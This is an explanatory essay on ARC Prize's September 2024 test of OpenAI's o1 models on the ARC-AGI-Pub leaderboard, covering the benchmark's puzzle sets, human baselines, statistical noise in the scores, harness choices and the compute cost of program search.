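# ARC Prize's September 2024 test of OpenAI o1 on ARC-AGI-Pub

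## The benchmark, the leaderboard and the new kind of model

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles designed to test how well people and machines handle unfamiliar problems. The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, published it in 2019, and in 2024 it was called simply ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Chollet uses to mean a system that can efficiently learn new skills nobody prepared it for. On 12 September 2024, the AI company OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The next day, ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had founded around the benchmark, published both models' scores. Its report, *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), put o1-preview at 18% on unpublished puzzles and argued that extra computation at answering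 time helps but that general intelligence still needs new ideas.

In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's next model, o3-preview, scored 75.7% on the same unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation, according to Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). *PotARCin* (2026) notes that reasoning models have now nearly saturated the benchmark. Judging the September post's argument in light of these later results takes some care about what the puzzles measure and which puzzles each score refers to.

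### A puzzle, and why Chollet wanted puzzles

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) includes an example puzzle about a diagonal line. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids. Each input contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output, the line continues until it hits the obstacle, then rebounds. The solver must infer this rule and construct the output for a final input grid, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer incorrect. In another puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. In a third, the answer is the object that appears most often.

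The grids use ten colours and measure at most 30 by 30 cells, with a median of about 9 by 10. A puzzle has about three worked examples. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, but the 2024 rules allow two. People see the grid in colour, while a language model usually gets it as rows of digits.

Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world. It draws on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which small children already have: that objects hold together and can be counted, and that shapes can be symmetrical or sit inside one another.

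Chollet designed ARC this way because developers who have unlimited training data, or who write enough of their own knowledge into a program, can reach any standard they like at chess without making the program good at anything else. We take strong chess as a sign of intelligence in a person only because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with some general ability that would also be useful elsewhere. That inference fails for a program that got its skill from its developers' knowledge or from unlimited data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Testing this requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, so each ARC puzzle has a new rule and only a handful of examples from which to learn it.

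In the interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why it should matter that a model copes badly with novelty if it has read everything. Chollet replied that the world keeps changing, so no amount of training covers what a system will later face. Patel also wondered whether models just had trouble reading the grids, since a person would struggle with rows of digits as well. Chollet answered that a language model trained on some of the puzzles easily solves small variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids. That is decent evidence that a model can read the kinds of grid it has practised on, but weaker evidence that it can read other kinds. He also admitted that the benchmark fell short of its own standard in places, because some puzzles overlap and some may resemble material found online.

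### Four sets of puzzles, and how people do on them

The 1,000 puzzles fall into four sets, which differ mainly in who may have seen them.

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Easy puzzles that teach the format |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | Researchers' tests of their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Checking commercial models |
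| Private evaluation | 100 | A few trusted people | Scoring the prize contest |

ARC Prize hand-picked the semi-private set in mid-2024, according to its *ARC-AGI-1*. The set is only semi-private because, to test a commercial model, ARC Prize must send the puzzles over the internet to the company that runs it. Under its current policy, ARC Prize requires those companies to agree to keep no data, but it concedes that some leakage is still possible.

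Human scores depend on who takes the test. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two early testers of the private set scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every puzzle. The best evidence on ordinary people is *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which came out in the same month as o1. The researchers recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, and gave most of them five random puzzles each. On the public evaluation set, the average success rate was 47.8% at the first attempt, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. On the easier training set, it was 72.6% within two. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles left before finishing. The two-attempt rate on that set would be 52.4% if all the puzzles they skipped were counted as failures and 65.4% if all were counted as successes.

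For 790 of the 800 public puzzles, at least one of the ten or so people who tried the puzzle solved it. People as a group can therefore solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, but a typical person does not. ARC Prize set its grand prize threshold at 85%, which Knoop called the lower bound of the human average. As Mitchell points out, that number came from earlier tests on part of the training set. It is well above what LeGris and colleagues found on the harder puzzles.

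No matching human figure exists for the semi-private set. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, list the lack of an official human baseline on the hidden puzzles among the benchmark's faults. The closest figure is the 60% from Mechanical Turk, which comes from a set that is probably easier.

### A second leaderboard for commercial models

ARC Prize opened its main contest on 11 June 2024 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Each entry could run for at most 12 hours on a single, fairly old graphics processor, with no internet connection. The prize for the first team to reach 85% on the private set and publish its code was $500,000, later raised to $600,000.

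With enough hardware, one can attack the puzzles by program search, which means generating a great many small programs and keeping those that turn each example input into its output. ARC Prize limited the hardware because it wanted to reward something cleverer. It cut the internet connection to keep the private puzzles private, but this also shut out the models that most people were curious about, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which run only on remote servers. On the day of the launch, Patel was already asking for a way to try the largest models. He suggested letting them in and holding back another set of puzzles to check whether companies were training on the ones they received.

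Later that month, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* announced ARC-AGI-Pub, where entrants could use the internet and any commercial model. They could spend up to $10,000 on running a system, and there was no prize. A system's main score came from the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and ARC Prize then verified it on the 100 semi-private ones. Entrants had to make their code open. For a new high score, ARC Prize would refund up to $2,500 of the cost of verification. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a Kaggle entry could use about $10 of computing, so the new leaderboard's spending limit was roughly a thousand times higher.

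The first results exposed a discrepancy between evaluation sets that were supposed to be equally hard. As a calibration exercise, ARC Prize reran the program that had won the 2020 contest, written by a competitor known as icecuber. It scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private set.

ARC Prize offered four possible reasons for the gap and said it did not know which was right: the sets are small, models may have seen the public puzzles in training, developers may have fitted their systems to those puzzles, or the public puzzles may be easier. Chance is a poor explanation for icecuber's 22-point gap, because with 400 and 100 puzzles the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. A language model's training data can't explain it either, since icecuber is a brute-force search with no language model. The remaining explanations are that the public puzzles are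 easier or that the developer had them available while writing the program.

Contamination is a concern with language models because the public puzzles and their solutions are on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and companies train their models on GitHub. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% on the public set and 14% on the semi-private set, while GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%. Either drop alone could be luck. A GPT-4o-based program search by the engineer Ryan Greenblatt did not drop, scoring 42% and 43%. ARC Prize later began treating a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, and the gap for icecuber's program is much larger than that. ARC Prize also says in its current policy that the public puzzles are easier. In any case, public and semi-private scores are different measurements and should not be compared.

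### What ARC Prize believed before the test

The big commercial models' poor scores fit a view that ARC Prize's founders already held. Knoop had co-founded Zapier, a company that automates office software, and was running about half of it when he read a paper in January 2022 on getting language models to reason step by step. It shocked him enough that he gave up his executive role to do AI research. When he came back to Chollet's benchmark, he expected to find that language models had solved it, as they had so many others, but they had made little progress. The best score on the private set rose from 20% in 2020 to about 33% at the start of 2024, while developers scaled up their base language models more than 10,000-fold, by Chollet and colleagues' estimate.

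Knoop argued in a July 2024 talk, *Zapier Founder Mike Knoop on Automation to AGI*, that progress toward AGI "has stalled out," in the words of the talk's summary. At the launch he had said that beating ARC would need new ideas and would probably take years. Chollet went further and described language models as an off-ramp on the path to AGI, because they drew money and people away from everything else.

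The flat scores show a stall in general intelligence only if ARC measures general intelligence, which was the point in dispute. The scores were also not completely flat. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 0% on the public evaluation set when asked directly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% four years later, though contamination may account for part of the increase.

Patel guessed that ARC would follow the pattern of earlier benchmarks, with scores rising slowly for years and then shooting to the top. He also said that many believers in scaling agreed that models needed some way to adapt while working on a problem, perhaps through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but thought this would be fairly simple to add to a large model. Chollet thought it would be harder and objected to calling it a detail. "It is everything. It is the important part," he said. Three months later,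 OpenAI released a model that made a serious attempt at this kind of adaptation.

### What OpenAI announced

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. For years, users had prompted ordinary language models to write one by asking them to think step by step. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a new approach, which was to train o1 with reinforcement learning on its chains of thought. OpenAI said this taught o1 to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was not working. It did not publish the algorithm, and it showed users only a summary of each chain.

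Long chains require more test-time compute, which is the computation a system uses to answer a question rather than to train. In Mitchell's comparison of older systems, a network that reads handwriting needs long training but then recognises a letter almost instantly, whereas Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no training and searched extensively at every move. o1 uses a lot of computation in training and a fair amount on each answer.

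OpenAI's central exhibit was a pair of charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with more training and also with more time spent thinking. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, which matters a good deal. If *C* is the compute per question, the second chart shows roughly

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₂ *C*,

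so that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points, *b*. Suppose *b* were 5. Another 20 points would then take four doublings, or 16 times the compute, and the 20 after that would take 256 times the original amount. OpenAI did not say how much compute any of the points on the chart stood for.

The scores themselves were striking. The table also includes Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where OpenAI ranked its models against human competitors.

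| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces, percentile | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

o1 scored 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers per question, enough to place it among the top 500 students in the United States. OpenAI also tested a version of o1 with further training in programming on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems. Under contest conditions, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions for each, it ranked in the 49th percentile. Its score would have passed the gold-medal line with 10,000 submissions per problem.

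ARC Prize's post began from the contrast between these results and o1's modest score on puzzles that many people find easy. But the headline figures came from the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, and the olympiad result came from a specialised offshoot. The stronger of the two models ARC Prize could test was o1-preview, for which the contrast is smaller but remains. O1-preview scored 45% on AIME with a single answer per problem, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, and 18% on the semi-private ARC set, compared with 5%.

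## How o1 was tested and what it scored

ARC Prize had about 24 hours with o1-preview and o1-mini before it published their scores. It ran both models through the harness (the prompt and surrounding software used to run a model) that it had already used for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5. Chollet and colleagues explain in their technical report on the 2024 contest that every model got the same direct prompt and gave one answer per puzzle. This approach, called pass@1, is a little stricter than the contest rules, which allow two attempts.

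ARC Prize did no tuning for o1 because it wanted, as far as possible, to measure the model itself "without layering on any optimization." It shared the notebook containing its harness and said that if anyone found a better way to prompt models of this kind, it would add their verified scores to the leaderboard.

| Model | Semi-private evaluation | Public evaluation | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
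| o1-preview | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 1.1 |

The scores of the three older models match those ARC Prize published in June, so it evidently reused them. The half-points on a set of 100 puzzles are presumably partial credit, since some ARC puzzles have two test grids and a model may solve only one.

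ARC Prize concluded that both o1 models beat GPT-4o on the public set and that o1-preview was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 400 puzzles, o1-preview solved 85 (21.2%) and Claude solved 84 (21%). o1-mini scored well below Claude, an ordinary language model without o1's special training, so that training did not make up for every other difference between models. People scored far higher than all five models. LeGris and colleagues' online workers scored 47.8% on the public set at their first attempt, which is the fair human comparison for a single answer and more than twice o1-preview's score.

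### The 21% that belongs to the other set

Many later accounts of AI progress on ARC give o1-preview's score as 21% and compare it with scores from the semi-private set. Knoop did this in December 2024 in a short list summarizing five years of progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reproduced the list in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), which he wrote on the day OpenAI announced o3. The list has GPT-4o at 5%, o1-preview at 21%, two versions of the full o1, and o3-preview at 76% and 87%.

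The 5% listed for GPT-4o is its score on the semi-private set; it scored 9% on the public set. The o3 figures are also semi-private scores, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The entry for o1-preview should therefore be its semi-private score, 18%.

The mistake may be partly due to a change in the leaderboard. In September, a system's main score still came from the public puzzles, and o1-preview's was 21%. By 18 December, the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) used scores from the semi-private puzzles. This change doesn't explain why Knoop used the semi-private figure for GPT-4o. The names are also confusing, because a score on the public leaderboard need not be a score on the public set. Interconnects contains a second mistake of this kind, where it says that o3 passed the 85% threshold on the public set.

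The wrong figure has a small effect in Knoop's list, where it makes o1-preview look three points better than it was and the jump to o3-preview three points smaller. The effect is larger in ratios. Going from 5% to 21% is more than a fourfold improvement over GPT-4o, but the improvement was 3.6-fold on the semi-private set and 2.4-fold on the public one. The comparison with Claude is distorted most. Comparing o1-preview's 21% with Claude's semi-private 14% gives o1-preview a seven-point lead, although the two models tied on the public set and were four points apart on the semi-private one.

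### What 100 puzzles can settle

Even the correct comparison between o1-preview and Claude is shaky, because 100 puzzles are not many. If a model has probability *p* of solving a puzzle drawn at random, its score on *n* puzzles has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For *p* = 0.18 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. A second set of 100 equally hard puzzles could easily have given o1-preview 14% or 22%. The difference between two models' scores is noisier, since both scores contain error. Treating the errors as independent gives the following for the semi-private set.

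| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview over Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| o1-preview over o1-mini | 8.5 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| o1-preview over GPT-4o | 13 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| o1-mini over GPT-4o | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real. o1's lead over GPT-4o is far larger than that, but its lead over Claude is well within the range that chance could produce. ARC Prize would have needed about 670 unpublished puzzles to establish a true four-point difference at these score levels.

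The models attempted the same puzzles, so their errors may not be independent. If they tend to solve the same ones, the true uncertainty is smaller than the table suggests. Even so, the scores are not convincing evidence that o1-preview is better than Claude. In the case most favourable to o1-preview, it solved all 14 of Claude's puzzles and four more. The evidence would then be those four puzzles, and four tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in eight.

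o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o holds up even under the opposite assumption, that the two models solved none of the same puzzles. o1-preview would then have solved 18 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o five that o1-preview missed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 100 tries. On the public set, the lead is nearly five standard errors. o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o is less certain, reaching about two standard errors only when the results from all 500 puzzles are combined.

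o1-preview scored about three points lower on the semi-private set than on the public one, and Claude scored seven points lower. A smaller drop might suggest that a model owed less to having seen the public puzzles in training, but these results are too noisy to show which model had memorised more. The two drops differ by about four points, with a standard error of about six. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 lost about as much as o1-preview did.

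o1-preview was clearly better at the ARC-AGI puzzles than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, but the test did not show whether it was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Times that do not add up

Running time matters because o1's accuracy depends on how long it thinks. As ARC Prize pointed out, a model that can vary how much computation it uses on each question has a score only for a given amount of computation. OpenAI had fixed that amount for o1-preview, did not disclose it, and did not let developers change it. The 18% is therefore o1-preview's score at one undisclosed setting. To compare it with Claude's 14%, we would also like to know how much computation each model used.

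ARC Prize reported time, and its figures conflict. In the table, o1-preview averages 4.2 minutes per puzzle, which comes to 28 hours for the 400 public puzzles. In the text, o1 took 70 hours on those puzzles. GPT-4o and Claude average 0.3 minutes in the table, or two hours in all, but the text gives 30 minutes. The two errors run in opposite directions, so they compound when one asks how much slower o1-preview was than Claude:

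- about 10 times, according to a sentence in the post;
- 14 times, from the averages in the table;
- 140 times, from the total running times.

ARC Prize did not explain the discrepancy. If the whole test took place within a day of the release, neither 28 nor 70 hours can be the elapsed time, so ARC Prize must have run many puzzles at once.

By all three ratios, o1-preview was at least ten times slower than Claude for about the same accuracy. But waiting time is not a good measure of computation, because it also depends on how busy a company's servers are and how fast its hardware runs, so the September figures don't support a precise statement about efficiency. A count of the tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) or the cost in dollars would have been more useful.

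### Was one plain harness fair?

Giving every model the same plain prompt makes the scores easy to compare, because ARC Prize puts no more work into one company's model than another's. It also lets anyone repeat the test. But such a simple setup may show only a small part of what a model can do.

The clearest case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% on the semi-private set when asked directly. In December 2024, ARC Prize verified a score of 53.6% on that set for a system the entrepreneur Jeremy Berman had built around the same model. Berman had Claude write small Python programs to turn input grids into output grids. Over several rounds, his software ran each program on the puzzle's worked examples, picked the programs that came closest to the correct outputs, and prompted Claude for variations on them. The system generated up to 500 programs for each puzzle.

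The 53.6% was not Claude's score alone. Berman's software checked candidate rules against the examples and threw out the bad ones, which Claude did not do in the plain test, and it used far more computation. Still, Claude evidently could write programs that solved many of the puzzles it had failed when asked directly. Its score of 14% was a poor guide to what someone could build with it, and the same may well have been true of o1-preview's 18%. ARC Prize seems to have expected this, since it invited readers to use o1 as a component of a larger system, as Greenblatt had done with GPT-4o.

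It is less clear whether the plain harness was unfair to o1 compared with the other models. ARC Prize had settled on the prompt before o1 existed, so it may have suited o1 badly. But o1 writes a long chain of thought whatever the prompt, while a model like GPT-4o may reason much less unless the user asks it to, so a direct prompt could have handicapped the older models more. To find out, ARC Prize would have had to try several prompts on each model, which it did not do in its one-day test.

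The argument over harnesses continued in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in which models play unfamiliar games without instructions. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Chollet replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that testers may use general settings open to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark. He granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue" but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings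 and costs.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and the other preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the other, at about $19,000. People soon confused the two kinds of score, much as they had with o1-preview's 21%. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) traces a widely repeated comparison, also printed by her own outlet, The Next Web, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness.

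The size of Astra's gap can't be used to estimate how much ARC Prize underrated o1 in 2024. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes many moves, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game repeatedly. Each puzzle in the o1 test was a single question with a single answer, so the harness had no earlier reasoning to discard.

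## Why the post said more computation would not be enough

ARC Prize published o1's scores as part of an argument about whether models of this kind could lead to general intelligence. It wrote that a language model answering in a single pass can only reapply programs it has memorised, where a "program" is any learned procedure for turning an input into an output. It conceded that a model can do more by working in steps. For example, if a puzzle requires finding the largest object, reflecting it and recolouring it, a model that has practised each operation separately may fail to produce the final grid in a single pass, but it can succeed by writing out the result of each operation before starting the next.

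ARC Prize said that repeated chains of thought allow this kind of recombination, which "genuinely unlocks greater generalization." It compared them to test-time fine-tuning, in which developers briefly retrain a model on the puzzle it is about to answer. But it thought both techniques were limited, because each further gain in accuracy takes far more computation than the last, and because o1 still depends on having seen similar reasoning in training.

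### The price of each extra point

ARC Prize pointed out that the accuracy of Greenblatt's program search on ARC rose log-linearly with compute, as accuracy did in OpenAI's AIME chart.

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) gave GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and in several text forms, along with examples of careful reasoning he had written himself. GPT-4o had to reason about the rule, then write it as a Python program. Greenblatt collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle and ran them on the puzzle's worked examples. He picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each had produced, and asked for corrections, which gave him about 3,000 more. He then took a majority vote among the programs that reproduced every example and submitted the three most common output grids. This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles. The 43% that ARC Prize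 quoted comes from a smaller run on the semi-private set, with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

Greenblatt measured the value of extra programs by varying their number, leaving out the correction step. His best prompt solved 30% of the puzzles with 1,024 programs and 34% with 2,048. The line he fitted through all his results rose by 3 percentage points each time the number of programs doubled.

Repeated guessing gives a line like this when puzzles vary widely in difficulty. If each program has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* programs is right is

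1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

which becomes large once *k* is around 1/*p*. Going from *k* to 2*k* programs therefore brings within reach the puzzles for which *p* lies between 1/(2*k*) and 1/*k*. If each such band contains about the same number of puzzles, each doubling adds the same number of points.

ARC Prize noted that any brute-force search has a similar curve. If a program has *n* steps, each chosen from *x* operations, there are *x*^*n* programs to try. With 100 operations, there are 100 million four-step programs and 10 billion five-step programs.

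The resemblance doesn't show that o1 works by brute force. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that an exponential rise in the computation needed is typical of brute force but sometimes occurs with refined methods too. It offers a guess that o1 was doing better than brute force, but says OpenAI's chart gives little evidence either way.

The two curves also measure different things, because Greenblatt could run each program on the examples and discard the failures, whereas OpenAI plotted the accuracy of single answers with no external check. ARC Prize's own claim that accuracy keeps rising with compute was conditional on such a check. OpenAI's olympiad results show how valuable one can be, since the specialised version of o1 reached gold-medal level only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50.

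Many problems have no such check. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman (2024) observed that a guess about an ARC rule is easy to test, but the soundness of an open-ended argument is hard to test. He therefore doubted that test-time compute alone would lead to AGI, even though he had just used a great deal of it to set the ARC record.

### Where the 100 million comes from

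To beat ARC by Greenblatt's route, ARC Prize estimated, one would have to generate more than 100 million programs per puzzle. It did not show its working, but the figure is easy to reconstruct. Take the grand prize threshold of 85% as the target, and start from 43% at 2,048 programs. Getting from 2,048 to 100 million takes log₂(100,000,000 / 2,048), or about 15.6 doublings. The estimate therefore implies a slope of

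(85 − 43) / 15.6 ≈ 2.7 points per doubling,

a little below Greenblatt's 3. Other reasonable choices give answers of the same general size.

| Starting point | Points per doubling | Programs per puzzle for 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 43% at 2,048 programs | 2.7 | 100 million |
| 43% at 2,048 programs | 3 | 34 million |
| 34% at 2,048 programs, without corrections | 3 | 270 million |
| 50% at about 8,000 programs, with corrections | 2.5 | 130 million |

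The slope in the last row comes from Greenblatt's projection that his full method would need about 2 million programs to reach 70%. The line would eventually pass 100%, and he expected it to start failing within ten more doublings, well short of 15.6. He also tried a curve that levels off near 100%. It fitted slightly worse, and under it reaching 85% would take even more doublings.

The cost would have been prohibitive. ARC-AGI-Pub entrants could spend $10,000 on 500 puzzles, so if Greenblatt kept to that limit, each of his programs cost at most about a cent. At that price, 100 million programs would cost roughly $1 million per puzzle.

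Cheaper computing weakens ARC Prize's practical objection, but the organization had another that would apply even if computation were free. It described intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns information into action, so a system that needs 100 guesses is less intelligent than its final answer suggests. It wrote that people, by contrast, see a handful of possible rules and check those.

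### A better model moves the whole curve

The estimate's weak point is that it assumes a fixed program generator. The projection of 100 million programs is for GPT-4o with Greenblatt's prompts. If a better model were ten times as likely to write a correct program for each hard puzzle, it would need a tenth as many programs for the same score, or 3.3 fewer doublings. At 3 points per doubling, it would score about 10 points higher for any given number of programs.

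Greenblatt's results already showed shifts of this size without any change of model. He calculated that his first prompt would need 1.5 million programs to reach 50%, and his best prompt 100,000. Using the correction step, he reached 50% with about 8,000.

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) changed the generator more directly. The researchers sampled 6,000 programs per puzzle from each of five open-weight models, half as first attempts and half as corrections. The models solved between 14% and 26% of the public evaluation set. The researchers then trained the models on programs from their own searches, including the failures. A program that fails its intended puzzle is still a correct solution to another puzzle, one whose outputs are whatever the program produced, so every failure can serve as a training example. After several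 rounds of training, some of them on the evaluation puzzles with the answers withheld, the same models solved between 36% and 45% with the same number of programs.

This experiment supports ARC Prize in one respect. With the smallest model left unchanged, further search was adding almost nothing by about 5,200 programs, so sampling more programs from a fixed generator can stop helping long before 100 million. But training the generator raised the best result that search could reach.

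Later program searches used far fewer programs than Greenblatt's line would predict. At 2.7 points per doubling, GPT-4o would need about 31,000 programs per puzzle to match the 53.6% that Berman got from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with at most 500. Eric Pang's *arc_agi* (2025) reports 77.1% on the semi-private set with ten programs per puzzle from Grok-4, a reasoning model made by xAI; GPT-4o would need about 13 million to match that. The program counts overstate the efficiency of Pang's system, because Grok-4 reasons at length before writing each program and scored 66.7% on its own. Pang also gave it a library of 538 programs saved from earlier puzzles. Even so, the system cost only $2.56 per puzzle. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports 79.6% at $8.42 per puzzle with the same model, using rules in plain English instead of Python. Neither system reached 85%, but both came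 much closer than seemed affordable under the September estimate.

A large enough constant-factor cut in costs answers the cost argument for ARC-AGI-1, because the benchmark is a fixed set of puzzles and such a cut will let a system reach the top score. Forethought notes that when costs grow exponentially, cutting them by a constant factor is usually a modest achievement, since the next few gains soon use up the saving. That is a reasonable worry about open-ended problems, which can always get harder.

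ARC Prize expected researchers to make search more efficient, perhaps by using deep learning to guide it. Chollet had recommended this in June, saying in remarks quoted in the comments on Greenblatt's post that a language model can direct a search to the right region of an enormous space of programs. The 100 million figure therefore supports only the conclusion that nobody would beat ARC simply by asking GPT-4o for more programs. It could not show how much search a better model would need.

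### Did brute force solve half of ARC?

To show that high scores need not involve intelligence, ARC Prize wrote that "at least 50%" of ARC could be solved by brute force and "zero AI," though no program had done this. Chollet and colleagues write in their technical report that 49% of the private puzzles were solved by at least one entry in the 2020 contest, and that the entries that solved them all used some form of brute-force search. The best single entry scored about 21%, according to Mitchell's *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, and a combination of the best two scored 31%.

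The 49% is what a contestant would have scored by knowing which entry to trust on each puzzle. Without knowing that, a contestant has to choose among many conflicting answers. Pourcel and colleagues measured the same problem in their own system. When they pooled the programs from all five models, at least one program was right on 57% of the puzzles, but a vote among the programs picked the right answer on only 52%.

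The phrase "zero AI" also leaves out what the developers contributed to the searches. A typical brute-force entry combines operations that its developer chose with ARC in mind, such as cropping an object or completing a symmetry. Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts skill that comes from a developer's knowledge. Hand-made operations don't guarantee success, though. Pang mentions an earlier system that searched with 77 of them and scored 4.5% on the public evaluation set.

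The figure shows that fairly crude methods could solve about half the private puzzles, which is a flaw in the benchmark. It doesn't show that one brute-force program could score 50%. In December ARC Prize gave the figure as "up to 50%," which is more accurate but still implies that enumeration could achieve the pooled result.

In June, ARC Prize had gone further, saying that brute force could solve all of ARC if compute were unlimited: "It wouldn't even be that expensive if you have a datacenter available." This conflicts with the September post less than it seems to, because a program made of ready-made operations takes far less compute to generate than one written by GPT-4o. But ARC Prize did not demonstrate its June claim.

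### Memorising the reasoning

ARC Prize thought o1 did so much better on AIME and programming contests than on ARC because it still works mainly in-distribution, on problems that resemble its training data. Inefficient search alone, in its view, did not explain the gap. By its account, OpenAI had added many synthetic chains of thought to the training data, so o1 had learned common ways of reaching an answer as well as common answers. ARC Prize called this a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning." o1 should therefore do well on exams and programming contests, which reuse familiar methods, but struggle on problems that require reasoning unlike any in its training data.

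This is hard to reconcile with the opening concession. If chains of thought let o1 combine procedures it already knows, ARC should suit it fairly well, since the puzzles require only new combinations of Core Knowledge. Either o1 was bad at combining procedures or ARC required some it had never learned, and ARC Prize did not say which.

The post also did not consider Patel's earlier suggestion that models might simply have trouble reading the grids. Greenblatt found GPT-4o's vision "terrible on grids". It often got colours and positions wrong, and it could not reliably read the cells in images of grids larger than 12 by 12. ARC Prize's harness may have avoided some of this by using text, but AIME problems still require much less ability to see shapes than ARC tasks do. Greenblatt did not think perception explained everything, because a clever person given only the text would still have done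 much better than GPT-4o.

Greenblatt had also challenged Chollet's related claim that language models do not learn anything while answering. He argued that three statements cannot all be true:

- Reaching 50% on ARC takes at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Choosing among about 6,000 programs does not count as that learning.
- Language models never learn while answering.

Greenblatt rejected the last statement. Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would fail, so GPT-4o must have worked out a good deal about each puzzle before any program was selected. Someone who believes that brute force solves half of ARC could reject the first statement instead. That is less convincing given that the 49% was a pooled figure, and Greenblatt thought the worry applied much less to his method than to a blind search.

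The most obvious evidence against ARC Prize's argument would have been a high score on unpublished puzzles from a model trained like o1 but with no practice on ARC. ARC Prize did not say what score would count against its argument. Without one, the argument is hard to refute, because a low score can mean that the puzzles lie outside the training distribution and a high score can mean that training has brought them inside it. A fair test would require measuring how closely a puzzle resembles the training data before seeing how the model does on it. OpenAI had disclosed far too little for that, which became a pressing problem when o3-preview scored 75.7% in December.

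ARC Prize guessed, and said it was guessing, that o1 searched through possible chains of thought, or backtracked, while answering. This was probably wrong. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued in December 2024 that o1 just writes one long chain, and a table that ARC Prize published in January 2025 lists o1 as using "no search." The mistake does little to weaken the post's argument, because OpenAI's chart shows the computation required rising exponentially whether or not o1 searches.

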